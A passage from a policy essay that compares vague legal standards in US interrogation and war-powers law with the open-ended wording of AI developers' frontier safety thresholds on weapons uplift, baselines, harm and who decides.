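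On mental pain, he assumed, as his predecessors had, that the waterboard threatened imminent death, and like them he found no prolonged harm. His evidence was a little better than theirs in 2002. He acknowledged that military trainees are in a very different position from prisoners, but he also had the CIA's experience with three prisoners. They had shown no mental harm in the 25 months since, according to doctors who worked for the CIA, which had done the waterboarding. A witness had recently told a Senate committee that some American trainees needed 15 years of therapy to get over the technique. In response, the Office of Legal Counsel cited the CIA's statement that neither it nor the Defense Department knew of anything to support the claim.

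Bradbury even addressed the litigation by victims of the Marcos government, which the earlier lawyers had not discussed. He argued that one man's case differed from the CIA's waterboarding because the interrogators had beaten him and then poured the water for about six hours. He admitted that an appeal court's use of the words "water torture" was a reason for continued care.

Under the new definition, Bradbury still concluded that waterboarding was not torture. His reasoning was more candid and the safeguards were stricter, and he granted that reasonable people might disagree with him. But Bybee's approval of waterboarding had not depended on the organ-failure standard, so removing that standard did not change the conclusion. The approval depended on the requirement that suffering and mental harm last a minimum length of time to count as torture, and Levin's opinion kept that requirement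 for both.

As it turned out, the CIA did not use the new approvals. It had waterboarded its third and last prisoner in March 2003.

### Techniques in combination

Interrogators combined these methods, and courts usually judge torture by the whole course of treatment. On the same day, Bradbury signed a second opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A to the Combined Use* (2005). He considered a prisoner whom interrogators might strip, shackle upright in a diaper, put on a liquid diet, slap, and push repeatedly against a flexible wall. They might also waterboard him during a period of sleep deprivation, which the CIA allowed to last up to 180 hours, or seven and a half days.

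Bradbury recognized that one method might leave a prisoner less able to bear the next, and that several tolerable methods might together become intolerable. He cited an experiment in which people's tolerance of pressure pain fell by about 9 percent after 40 hours without sleep. He still approved the combination, reasoning that sleep deprivation did not make waterboarding last longer, and that waterboarding did not lengthen the sleep deprivation or make it much worse. Suffering had to be both intense and long to count as torture, so an intense but brief method could pass, and so could a long one that, with doctors watching, was not intense enough. Bradbury did not accept that using the two together changed that conclusion.

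Philbin disagreed. He had defended the old reading of "severe pain" against Levin. But he thought that once the office recognised physical suffering as a separate category, it could no longer say that keeping a man shackled to the ceiling for days while using other techniques on him did not qualify. In Bradbury's recollection, Philbin wanted to go back to the more permissive reading of 2002. On either account, Philbin believed that the new definition should have changed the result, which suggests that the wording allowed a different answer and that another lawyer might have given one.

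The Deputy Attorney General, James Comey, accepted the first opinion but tried to stop the second. He thought it irresponsible to approve combinations of techniques without considering a particular prisoner. In an April 2005 email quoted by the Office of Professional Responsibility, he wrote that Gonzales, by then Attorney General, had described "great pressure" from Vice President Cheney to complete both opinions. Comey also worried that Bradbury, who was running the office and hoped to be appointed permanently, would be open to such pressure. Bradbury firmly denied this. He said that the White House had pressed him about timing but never about the outcome, and that the President had already approved his nomination, though the investigators could not confirm the date of that approval.

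### What the interrogators had done

In May 2004, before Bradbury wrote, the CIA's inspector general reported on how the agency had used the waterboard. He counted 83 applications to Abu Zubaydah in August 2002 and 183 in March 2003 to Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who had planned the 11 September attacks. Each application was a separate pouring of water, and one session could include several. Most of Abu Zubaydah's lasted less than 10 seconds. He took the figure of 83 from videotapes, some of which were blank or broken, so the true number may be higher.

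The CIA's method also differed from the one the OLC had approved, which was like the procedure in military training, where an instructor dampens a cloth with a small, controlled amount of water. The CIA's interrogators poured large volumes over the cloth, and one of the psychologists who did this acknowledged the difference. Bradbury quoted these findings in a footnote to the first opinion and replied that the new limits and closer medical supervision had dealt with them. The Office of Professional Responsibility later doubted that his reply was reasonable. The CIA had given similar assurances in 2002, and interrogators had not kept to them.

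Bradbury also quoted guidelines from the CIA's medical office. Its doctors warned, from what they called "limited experience", that a prisoner might give up, let his airways fill with water and lose consciousness. They said the interrogator should then set him upright and thrust below his breastbone to force the water out.

The Senate Intelligence Committee described some of that experience in December 2014, when it published the summary of a study based on CIA records. During one session Abu Zubaydah became completely unresponsive, with bubbles rising through his open mouth. A medical officer who attended Mohammed's interrogation said the sessions had become a series of near drownings. The committee found that the CIA had treated prisoners far more brutally than it told the Justice Department and that its techniques were not effective for getting intelligence. It also found a photograph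 showing a waterboard, surrounded by buckets, at a prison where the CIA had no record of using one.

In its reply, the CIA accepted that it had been unprepared to run prisons, had managed the programme badly at first and had made some inaccurate statements about it. It denied systematically or deliberately misleading anyone. It also maintained that prisoners subjected to the techniques had provided valuable intelligence, though it thought nobody could know whether other methods would have produced it too. The committee's Republicans complained that the study's staff had not interviewed the officers involved. The lack of interviews matters for judging what the officers intended, but much less for judging what happened in the sessions, because CIA staff had recorded them at the time.

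### The misconduct inquiry

The Office of Professional Responsibility finished its investigation in July 2009 and concluded that Yoo and Bybee had committed professional misconduct by failing to give thorough, objective and candid advice. It did not assess whether their answer about waterboarding was right. It planned to refer both men to the state bar authorities, which can suspend or disbar a lawyer.

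The investigators were less critical of Bradbury. They had serious concerns about his objectivity and thought some of his conclusions were hard to reconcile with the plain meaning of the words, but they did not find misconduct. He wrote his opinions carefully and disclosed their weak points.

David Margolis, a senior career official at the Justice Department, reviewed the findings on Yoo and Bybee and declined to adopt them on 5 January 2010. According to the summary in Document Afterlives, he held that a lawyer commits misconduct only by breaking a "known, unambiguous obligation or standard", and that the investigators had not identified one. He did find that the two men showed poor judgment by overstating how certain their conclusions were and giving too little weight to the arguments against them. The department then dropped the referral.

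Margolis had a fair point, because it is unjust to end someone's career under a rule nobody had stated clearly beforehand. But "thorough", "objective" and "candid" are words of degree as well. The lawyers had read an open-ended qualifier in their client's favour, and they avoided discipline partly because the rules of professional conduct were also open-ended. The courts had provided no check either, since nobody had been prosecuted under the torture statute by the time the CIA's inspector general reported in 2004.

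### A general standard for the CIA

In the Detainee Treatment Act of December 2005, Congress began to take the decision about what counted as torture away from government lawyers. The act followed the release of photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Senator John McCain, whom the North Vietnamese had tortured as a prisoner of war, led the effort. The White House asked for an exception for national emergencies but did not get one.

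For prisoners held by the military, the act allowed only the interrogation techniques listed in the Army Field Manual. It also banned subjecting anyone in American custody, including the CIA's prisoners, to "cruel, unusual, and inhumane treatment or punishment" of the kind the US Constitution prohibits.

The second rule is, in ordinary language, broader than the torture statute, and Congress enacted it as a new restriction. But the OLC had decided seven months earlier that the same wording would not restrict the CIA's programme. The Senate had used this constitutional wording when it ratified the Convention Against Torture, and Bradbury considered what it would mean for the CIA in a third opinion, of 30 May 2005. He took the test to be whether the treatment "shocks the conscience", which courts decide partly by asking what the government was trying to achieve. Since the CIA was trying to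 prevent terrorist attacks, he concluded that all thirteen techniques, including the waterboard, would pass.

This test was more flexible than "severe", because the cruelty it permitted rose with the importance of the goal. It also made the CIA's claims of success part of the legal argument. Bradbury relied on a CIA memorandum that credited the harsh techniques with producing information that led to the arrest of an American, José Padilla, in May 2003. The authorities had actually arrested him in May 2002, before the OLC approved the techniques. Bradbury told the Office of Professional Responsibility that it was not his role to investigate the facts.

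John Bellinger, a lawyer at the State Department, thought the May 2005 opinion had been "written backwards" from the result. He objected again in 2007, as Bradbury prepared to approve a reduced set of six techniques under the 2005 act and the Geneva Conventions. Bellinger asked whether the average American would agree that a naked, shackled prisoner was not being humiliated, and warned that Bradbury's careful parsing had "missed the forest for the trees". Bradbury rejected almost all of his criticisms and issued the opinion that July. The techniques no longer included the waterboard, although no lawyer had ruled it out. As Bradbury understood it, the CIA had removed it from the list after talks with McCain.

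### The Army Field Manual as a closed list

In 2008 Congress voted to hold the CIA to the manual as well, but President Bush vetoed the bill. He argued that the manual was written for soldiers dealing with ordinary prisoners of war, and that anyone could read it online, so al-Qaeda could train its members to resist everything in it. On 22 January 2009 President Obama imposed the same rule by executive order. He also told officials not to rely on anything the Justice Department had written about interrogation law between 11 September 2001 and his inauguration on 20 January 2009.

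A later president could have cancelled that order without Congress's approval, so Congress put the rule into law in section 1045 of the defence act for 2016, after the Senate voted 78 to 21 for it. The section allows interrogators to use only the techniques that the manual authorises and lists. It covers people held by any American agency in an armed conflict, but exempts the FBI and other law enforcement bodies, which have their own rules for questioning suspects.

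The manual, issued in September 2006, describes 18 approaches that trained interrogators may use, including direct questions, offers of small rewards, silence, and a routine in which one interrogator is harsh and the other kind. A nineteenth, separation, is in an appendix with its own restrictions. The manual also bans several practices by name, including waterboarding, although anything not on the list is already forbidden.

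Under the torture statute, the CIA could propose a technique, and a lawyer had to decide whether the suffering it caused would be severe, using predictions the agency supplied. Anything he did not find to be torture could go ahead. A list of permitted techniques differs from a word of degree like "severe" mainly because the lawyer only has to check whether the technique is on it. If it isn't, the answer is no, however confident the doctors are and however urgent the threat. He would have to give that answer about the waterboard whether he hoped to approve it or forbid it.

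The list rules out harmless methods that nobody thought to include, and it allows no exception for a real emergency, though the White House had wanted one in 2005. A list is workable for interrogation because a government chooses its techniques in advance, whereas an AI developer often finds out what a model can do only after building it.

The list still requires some judgment. One of the 18 approaches lets an interrogator play on a fear the prisoner already has, without threatening or coercing him, and people can disagree about when playing on a fear becomes a threat or coercion. But the list leaves much less room for disagreement than the word "severe" did, because no reading of that approach would allow pouring water over a prisoner's face.

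A more serious weakness is that the Defense Department writes the manual and can revise it. If the department added a harsh technique, the law would permit every agency to use it. To guard against this, Congress required the department, in Section 1045, to review the manual regularly to ensure its methods do not involve force or the threat of force, and to publish any revision 30 days before it takes effect. These conditions would make it difficult to change the manual quietly, but the department could still add a harsh technique openly if its lawyers were willing to describe it as free of force.

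The fiercest dispute is over Appendix M, which allows interrogators, with approval from senior commanders, to separate a prisoner from other prisoners for 30 days at first, with extensions possible. They may not use separation on prisoners of war. If they have no suitable place to hold a prisoner alone, they may use goggles and earmuffs for up to 12 hours. The appendix guarantees at least four hours of continuous sleep in every 24. In 2014 the United Nations Committee Against Torture objected that interrogators could keep a prisoner on four hours a night for weeks, which would amount to ill-treatment, and asked the United States to change the rule. The US government answered that four hours is a minimum, not a target, and that the manual's general ban on cruel treatment still applies. Both descriptions of the text are accurate. An interrogator who wanted to exhaust a prisoner could begin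 by treating the minimum as the norm, and stopping him would again depend on how someone interpreted the word "cruel".

The rule stayed in force through Donald Trump's first term, although he had campaigned in 2016 on bringing back waterboarding "and a hell of a lot worse". Early in 2017 the press obtained a draft order that would have reopened the question, but Trump did not sign it and said he would defer to his defence secretary, who opposed torture. Section 1045 was still law when Trump returned to office in January 2025. He could revoke Obama's order on his own authority, but only Congress can repeal the section.

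## "Hostilities" and the sixty-day limit on undeclared wars

Lawmakers can also limit what officials do with a vague rule by putting a number in it, as Congress did in the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which it passed over President Nixon's veto. The resolution gives a president sixty days to fight without Congress's approval. But the count starts only when American forces enter "hostilities", or are clearly about to, and Congress did not define the word.

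### How the clock works

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and after Vietnam Congress passed the War Powers Resolution to stop presidents from drifting into wars without a vote. A president who sends forces into hostilities, or into a situation where the circumstances clearly indicate "imminent involvement in hostilities", has to tell Congress within 48 hours. He then has sixty days to end the operation unless Congress declares war, authorises the operation or extends the deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* explains that the deadline applies even if he fails to make a required report. He can take up to thirty more days only if he certifies in writing that he needs them to withdraw the troops safely.

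Presidents' lawyers have mostly accepted the sixty-day limit. The OLC concluded in 1980 that Congress could impose it, and the State Department confirmed in 2011 that this was still the government's view. A president who wants to keep fighting after sixty days therefore has good reason to argue that the fighting does not count as "hostilities."

Few people can stop the president. Courts have never enforced the War Powers Resolution. Congress originally gave itself the power to order troops home by a vote of both houses that the president could not veto, but most lawyers have thought that power unconstitutional since a 1983 Supreme Court decision. Congress now needs a two-thirds majority in each house to bind an unwilling president.

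### Libya in 2011

American forces began striking Libya on 19 March 2011, in a coalition that the United Nations Security Council had authorised to protect civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's army. President Obama reported to Congress on 21 March, which made 20 May the sixtieth day. On 4 April the United States handed command to NATO. After that it mostly supplied intelligence and refuelled other countries' aircraft, but its planes still attacked air defences and its drones fired at other targets. Congress had not approved the operation by 20 May, and Obama did not end it. On 15 June his administration told Congress that the operation did not amount to hostilities.

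Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended this position before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 28 June. Koh (2011), in *Libya and War Powers*, argued that four features of the operation together kept it outside the sixty-day rule. The mission was narrow, because American forces were supporting allies who were carrying out a Security Council resolution. American troops faced little danger, and none had died. Without ground troops, the operation was unlikely to grow into a larger war. The military means were also modest. Allied aircraft flew most of the missions, and since the handover American forces had dropped a tiny fraction of the more than 23,000 weapons they delivered in the 78-day campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999. Koh allowed that he might have reached a different conclusion if any one of the four features had been absent.

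Koh had good evidence that Congress left "hostilities" undefined on purpose. Senator Jacob Javits, one of the resolution's main sponsors, had said that it relied on past experience "without endeavoring specifically to define it". When someone at a House hearing objected that "hostilities" was a fuzzy term, Javits agreed and said the decision "would be for the President to make". Koh thought this was sensible, since a mechanical rule could force a president to abandon a small operation at the worst moment.

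Past practice helped him too. In 1975 Congress asked the executive branch what it understood "hostilities" to mean. Lawyers at the State and Defense Departments answered that it meant American units were "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with enemy units, and suggested that sporadic attacks might not count. Later presidents had avoided the sixty-day rule in much bloodier situations than Libya. In Lebanon in 1983, the Reagan administration denied that its marines were in hostilities after attackers had killed four of them and wounded several dozen. In Somalia in 1993, under President Clinton, more than two dozen American soldiers died in ground combat. If those were not hostilities, it is hard to see why an air operation with no American casualties should be. Leaders of both parties in Congress had said much the same. John Boehner, the Republican Speaker of the House, said on 1 June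 that the administration had met the law's requirements.

Koh's main difficulty was a sentence in the House committee's report on the 1973 bill. The drafters had replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because they considered it "somewhat broader in scope". They meant it to cover even a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired, if there was a clear and present danger of fighting. Senator Richard Lugar therefore asked Koh whether American forces were in an armed conflict in Libya. Koh answered in *Questions for the Record Submitted to Legal Adviser Harold Hongju Koh* (2011) that for the purposes of international law they were. But if "hostilities" is the broader term, it must include every armed conflict. Koh said the two terms involved separate tests and the House report had not clearly defined either. Chesney, a law professor, judged in *Koh's Written Testimony on the WPR* (2011),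 written on the day of the hearing, that Koh was struggling on this point.

The record of past practice is also weaker than it looks, because the executive branch built most of it alone and in its own favour. When Congress did respond to the Lebanon deployment, it passed a law declaring that the sixty-day clock had started, though it also authorised the marines to stay for 18 months. Bauer, who was White House Counsel in 2011 and supported Koh's reading, later conceded in Executive Functions' *Law and Process in the Iran Attack* that the use of precedent can be "a rigged game", because government lawyers who have to defend a president's use of force draw on precedents that their predecessors wrote.

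Some of the administration's own lawyers disagreed. In mid-June 2011 the *New York Times* reported that Caroline Krass, the acting head of the OLC, and Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's general counsel, had told the White House that the air campaign did amount to hostilities (discussed in Goldsmith 2011, *President Obama Rejected DOJ and DOD Advice, and Sided with Harold Koh*). On their reading, Obama had to end the campaign or scale it back after 20 May, but he chose the view of Koh and Bauer. According to Lawfare's *Liveblogging Session 7*, Charlie Savage, who reported the story, later explained that Krass and Johnson would have let the mission continue if the United States had stopped firing missiles.

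Presidents rarely reject the OLC's advice. The word "hostilities" was open to interpretation, but Krass and Johnson both thought it covered firing missiles at another country's forces, even though they worked for Obama and had no obvious reason to embarrass him. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee agreed with them and approved a bill stating that the operations since 4 April did "constitute hostilities". The bill never became law, and the NATO operation continued until 31 October, more than five months after the deadline.

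### The boat strikes of 2025

On 2 September 2025 American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean and killed 11 people whom the Trump administration accused of smuggling drugs. Trump reported the strike to Congress on 4 September, so the sixty days ended on 3 November. Shortly before then, Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder on War Powers Resolution 60-Day Clock for Boat Strikes* counted at least 13 further attacks and more than 60 deaths.

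In the last days before the deadline, T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the OLC, told a small group of lawmakers that the strikes could continue because they did not meet the definition of hostilities. Lyngaas reported the briefing for CNN in *Justice Department tells Congress Trump doesn't need its approval for military strikes*. A senior official gave the reasoning in the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements*, saying that even at its broadest the resolution had applied to "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way". Drones were carrying out most of the strikes, and the ships that launched them were too far away for the boats' crews to hurt anyone on board.

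This argument has a basis in history because, as Koh had pointed out, the Congress of 1973 was mainly worried about American soldiers trapped in another Vietnam. Roll Call (2025) reported that the White House also relied on legal opinions from the Reagan and Clinton years. But Koh had needed four conditions together, while the official relied almost entirely on the danger to American troops. American forces in the Caribbean also had no Security Council resolution behind them and no allied operation to support. If danger to Americans is the only test, an attack counts less as hostilities the more one-sided it is, and a president with long-range weapons could bomb people who cannot shoot back indefinitely.

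The administration had also treated the strikes differently in September. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution*, by former government lawyers Tess Bridgeman and Brian Finucane, argues that only the provision on hostilities could have required Trump to report the first strike, because he had not sent combat troops into another country. On that view, the administration counted the first strike as hostilities in September but no longer classified the same kind of attack that way by November.

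The Quaker lobbying group FCNL (2026) pointed out a further inconsistency in the administration's position, which was that the strikes were part of an armed conflict but were not hostilities. Both claims helped the administration. In an armed conflict, a government may kill enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them, which it generally may not do to suspected smugglers in peacetime. And if there were no hostilities, the administration did not have to ask Congress.

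### The war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Trump notified Congress on 2 March, and the sixty days ran out on 1 May. Trump had ordered a two-week ceasefire on 7 April and later extended it. On 30 April Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that the sixty-day clock "pauses or stops" during a ceasefire. The next day Trump wrote to Congress that there had been no exchange of fire since 7 April and that the hostilities "have terminated", as Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026) reported.

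Unlike the Libya and boat-strike arguments, his letter admitted that hostilities had begun, which presidents of both parties usually avoid doing. A real peace would have stopped the sixty-day clock. Goldsmith wrote in Executive Functions' *Trump's Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy* that if the two sides had made peace in April and the troops had started to leave, there would have been no hostilities on 1 May under almost any definition.

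The troops did not leave, and on 13 April the United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports. The OLC had advised in 1962 that a blockade is an act of war. On 19 April an American destroyer fired into the engine room of an Iranian ship, the *Touska*, and marines seized it. On 4 May American forces shot down Iranian drones and cruise missiles and destroyed six speedboats. The next day the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that Iran had attacked American forces more than ten times since the ceasefire. Trump had also told an audience in Florida, on the day he sent the letter, "We're in a war." By 5 May the administration's position was hard to defend even under the narrow 1975 definition, which depends only on whether the two sides are exchanging fire.

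Goldsmith concluded that the argument was "so large a legal stretch as to be wrong", but he also showed where it came from. In 1987 and 1988 the Reagan administration fought Iranian forces in the Persian Gulf for at least ten months and reported each clash as a separate incident, often adding that it considered the matter closed. Each report started a new sixty-day period, a practice Finucane calls "salami-slicing". President Obama did something similar in the first months of the campaign against Islamic State in 2014, as did President Biden against Iranian-backed militias in 2023 and 2024.

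On 7 June, 38 Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to Trump that the clock "does not have a pause button" and asked him to publish any OLC opinion behind his letter. On 23 June the Senate joined the House in directing him to withdraw from the war. This was the first time both chambers had given a president such a direction under the 1973 law, according to Zengerle (2026) in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*. But a president can probably ignore this kind of resolution, and the administration answered that there were no hostilities to withdraw from. The next day the Senate rejected a version that would have been binding if enacted.

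The fighting resumed on 7 July, after Iran struck commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Trump sent Congress a new notice dated 10 July, according to Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026) reported that this opened a new sixty-day window, which would have lasted into September. On 24 September the Senate rejected another resolution by 49 votes to 50. Two months later, in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, Anderson (2026) was still looking for a way for Congress to stop the war, and did not think the Democrats' victory in the November elections had created a straightforward one.

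### "Imminent" in the white paper on targeted killing

The 1973 resolution also covers situations where hostilities are clearly imminent, and this was Goldsmith's main reason for rejecting the Iran letter. The administration could have replied that no fighting was imminent after the ceasefire, but he noted that this would be hard to reconcile with how broadly the United States defines "imminence" when it justifies using force.

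The best-known statement of that broad meaning came in a white paper from Obama's Justice Department, published by NBC News in February 2013, on killing American citizens abroad who were senior leaders of al-Qaeda. The department's lawyers wrote that such a killing was lawful if a high-level official had decided that the man posed an imminent threat of violent attack, if capture was not feasible, and if the operation followed the laws of war. But they did not require clear evidence of a specific attack "in the immediate future". It could be enough that he had recently taken part in activities that posed such a threat and that nothing suggested he had given them up. They had a serious reason, since al-Qaeda plotted continuously and in secret, and a government that waited for the last moment might wait too long. Still, most people use "imminent" for something that is about to happen. The lawyers'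 reading loosened a condition for killing and so gave officials more freedom to act, as the lawyers of 2002 had done by narrowing a prohibition.

### Why the number did not hold

In all three conflicts, the administration reached the deadline during an operation it wanted to continue, then concluded that the operation was not "hostilities", or no longer was. It therefore did not have to dispute the sixty-day figure. A fixed limit does not restrain an administration that can decide when the count starts and stops. A numerical threshold for an AI model would likewise not restrain a developer that could decide whether the test applied.

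The deadline did set a date by which each administration had to be ready to defend itself, and the arguments over Libya, the boats and Iran became public largely because of it. Goldsmith thinks the resolution also helped build political pressure over Iran, because it let Democrats force repeated votes that some Republicans found awkward. But in May, Axios' *Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers* (2026) reported that some Democrats feared Republican leaders would block such votes on the ground that there were no "hostilities" to vote on.

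Bridgeman and Finucane want Congress to define "hostilities", shorten the deadline and cut off funding automatically when the deadline passes. The definition matters most, because a thirty-day limit is no stricter than a sixty-day one if the clock never starts. "Armed conflict", the phrase that the drafters discarded in 1973, might have worked better. Koh accepted that Libya was an armed conflict, and the Trump administration said the same of the boat strikes and the war on Iran. In May 2026 the admiral commanding American forces in the region told senators that the armed conflict with Iran was continuing because of the blockade.

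"Armed conflict" is not necessarily a clearer term than "hostilities". Administrations have accepted it partly because the laws of war permit killing that would otherwise be illegal, and because accepting it did not start the sixty-day clock. If it had, their lawyers would have had a reason to read it narrowly too. But a president who denied that he was in an armed conflict would also have weakened his legal case for the strikes.

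## The open words in developers' current thresholds

Presidents' lawyers argued over one undefined word in the War Powers Resolution. A lawyer for an AI developer would find several undefined words in a single sentence of the safety framework that the company itself wrote.

Most of the frameworks have changed in the past year. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in July 2026. The current versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* date from April, and the current version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) dates from February. xAI, which makes the Grok models, has had its framework (2026) in force since 30 June. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is from 2025, but OpenAI says it "remains the foundation" of its approach. Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework for the Paris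 AI summit in February 2025, and Amazon's Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) were still applying it to a new model, Nova 2.0 Lite, in January 2026.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, observed in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that most developers' frameworks contain "slight variations on the same core" threshold for biological weapons. A model meets this threshold if it can significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. Developers call the extra ability a person gets from a model "uplift".

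The open words in these thresholds do five different jobs.

| Job | Examples | What the words leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | Anthropic: "significantly help"; Microsoft: "meaningful uplift" | How much help is enough |
| Actor | Anthropic: "basic technical backgrounds"; Amazon: "non-subject matter expert" | Whom the model has to help |
| Baseline | Google DeepMind: "a baseline without generative AI"; Microsoft: "including currently available open-weights models" | What the person could have used instead |
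| Harm | Google DeepMind: "expected harm at severe scale"; Anthropic: "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | How many deaths, or how much damage |
| Who must be satisfied | Anthropic: "if we determine"; xAI: "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence" | Whose doubts count |

### Degree and actor

Defining a word of degree does not always make it more precise. Meta requires safeguards once a model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, but its glossary defines this as being "a material factor", and "material" is also a word of degree.

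Amazon also uses "material", but as one of three conditions. The model must give "expert-level, interactive instruction", the uplift must be material, and it must enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. A lawyer who wanted the model released would find "reliably" the most useful of these terms. If one novice in ten succeeded with the model's help, most people would be alarmed, but the lawyer could argue that a method that fails nine times in ten is not reliable.

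Microsoft's risk scale has a gap. "Some assistance" to an expert developing a known weapon is a medium risk, and "meaningful uplift" to someone with a scientific or technical education is a high one. No level covers help to someone with that education that is real but less than meaningful. A lawyer could argue that such help is a medium risk, in which case Microsoft would be allowed to release the model under its ordinary rules.

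Google DeepMind asks whether uplift would result in additional "expected harm at severe scale", and puts no adjective before "uplift". Expected harm is normally the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so an extra one-in-a-million chance of an attack that kills ten million people adds ten expected deaths. The framework does not specify whether "severe scale" applies to the ten expected deaths or the ten million possible ones. The company measures uplift in "reference scenarios" that the framework does not describe.

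The choice of actor can determine a test's result. A computing graduate and a microbiology graduate both fit Anthropic's example of a basic technical background, but the first may fail at laboratory work with or without a model, while the second may manage much of it alone. Google DeepMind describes its actors by their resources ("low to medium resourced") rather than their knowledge, so a wealthy beginner might not count.

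### Baseline and harm

How much a model helps someone depends on what it is compared with. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. Neither baseline changes as models improve. Amazon compares with public research and existing tools, "such as internet search", but does not say whether a rival's chatbot counts as an existing tool. Microsoft includes whatever is currently available, including open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic names no baseline for its basic weapons threshold, but suggests the best models of 2023 as the baseline for novel weapons.

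If developers compare each new model only with the best one already on the market, a large increase in risk can pass as a series of small ones. Suppose each year's model raises a novice's chance of success by three percentage points over the previous best. No single release looks significant, but after five years the chance has risen by 15 points. The Reagan administration similarly reported each clash with Iran in the Persian Gulf as a separate incident.

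Still, Microsoft has a fair argument that withholding a model protects hardly anybody if anyone can download another that gives the same help. Google DeepMind accepts this reasoning at a later stage. It uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, but when it then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider that other public models are as capable and less well guarded. Meta uses both baselines. It counts an outcome as catastrophic only if nobody could bring it about today without general-purpose AI, but the control group in its uplift studies may use "existing AI models".

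The words for harm differ even more. California's Senate Bill 53, which xAI (2025) quoted in its previous framework, defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. OpenAI sets the threshold for "severe harm" at thousands of people. Google DeepMind has lighter requirements for "significant" harm than for "severe" harm, but gives no number for either.

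Anthropic prefers the plain meaning of "catastrophic risk" to any statutory definition, but that meaning leaves both the company and its critics room to argue. Most people would call a chemical attack that killed 500 commuters a catastrophe. A lawyer could reply that Anthropic's examples, "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", are on another scale, and that 500 deaths do not destabilise global systems. The lawyer would have to explain why a footnote about "catastrophic risk" governs the words "catastrophic damages" in the weapons threshold, but could probably find an argument.

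### Who has to be satisfied

An outsider can appeal to the ordinary meaning of "significantly", but has less basis for challenging the phrase "if we determine". Anthropic uses that phrase in its threshold for AI that automates AI research. Read literally, a model with this ability would not meet the threshold until the company had concluded that it did. In 2002, the OLC's lawyers similarly made an interrogator's guilt depend on what he honestly believed. Anthropic's weapons threshold is better in this respect because it depends on what a model can do, regardless of what anyone has concluded about it.

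Nearly everyone who makes these decisions works for the developer. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to him, assign the risk level. Microsoft gives the final decision to executive officers or their delegates, who must also check that staff made "a good faith attempt" to find out what the model could do. Amazon leaves the decision to senior leadership. Google DeepMind refers to "the appropriate governance function" without naming anyone.

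xAI's discretion has grown. Under its December 2025 framework, a model could be released only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The version that replaced it drops both numbers. It requires risks to stay within "acceptable levels" and mentions risk tiers without publishing them. The old limits were weak safety standards, since a model that lied 49 percent of the time could have passed and both numbers measured how a model behaved rather than what it was capable of. But other researchers could have checked the MASK result by running the test themselves, and they have no comparable way to check whether a risk is "acceptable".

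xAI also writes that frontier models can already give "meaningful uplift" in planning and carrying out cyberattacks. At Microsoft, meaningful uplift to less skilled attackers can make a model high-risk. At xAI the same words are only background, because no published threshold depends on them.

Outside reviewers have noted how much developers leave to their own judgment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review on the newsletter site Substack, calls the latest version an improvement but says it "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also grades developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), compared developers' methods in *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). It noted that Anthropic, under an earlier version of its policy, had not explained how it defined its thresholds and had called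 itself "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold".

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic kept a list of specific weapons capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards, but shared it only with selected organisations, such as the government-run AI Safety Institute. There is good reason not to publish a detailed list, since it might help someone planning an attack. But without it the public cannot tell whether the company is applying the list or has changed it, just as the public in 2003 could not tell how the OLC read "severe".

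The developers openly acknowledge this. Google DeepMind warns that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility" while the science is still developing. Anthropic writes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and that ultimately third parties should probably judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

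### "Significantly help" in an invented trial

Testing Anthropic's basic weapons threshold by having novices try to make a weapon would be unsafe. Researchers can instead give volunteers harmless tasks that require some of the same skills, and compare those who have the model with those who do not. The following trial and all its numbers are invented.

A developer recruits volunteers with undergraduate science degrees and randomly divides them into two groups. One group may use the internet and the new model, and the other may use only the internet. Each volunteer attempts one step of a harmless five-step laboratory project. Thirty percent of the volunteers with the model succeed, compared with 20 percent of those without it.

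A cautious assessor would point to the relative gain. The model raised the success rate by half, and doctors would be delighted with a drug that did as much for recovery. The developer's lawyer would point out that the absolute gain was only ten percentage points, and that seven in ten volunteers failed even with the model's help.

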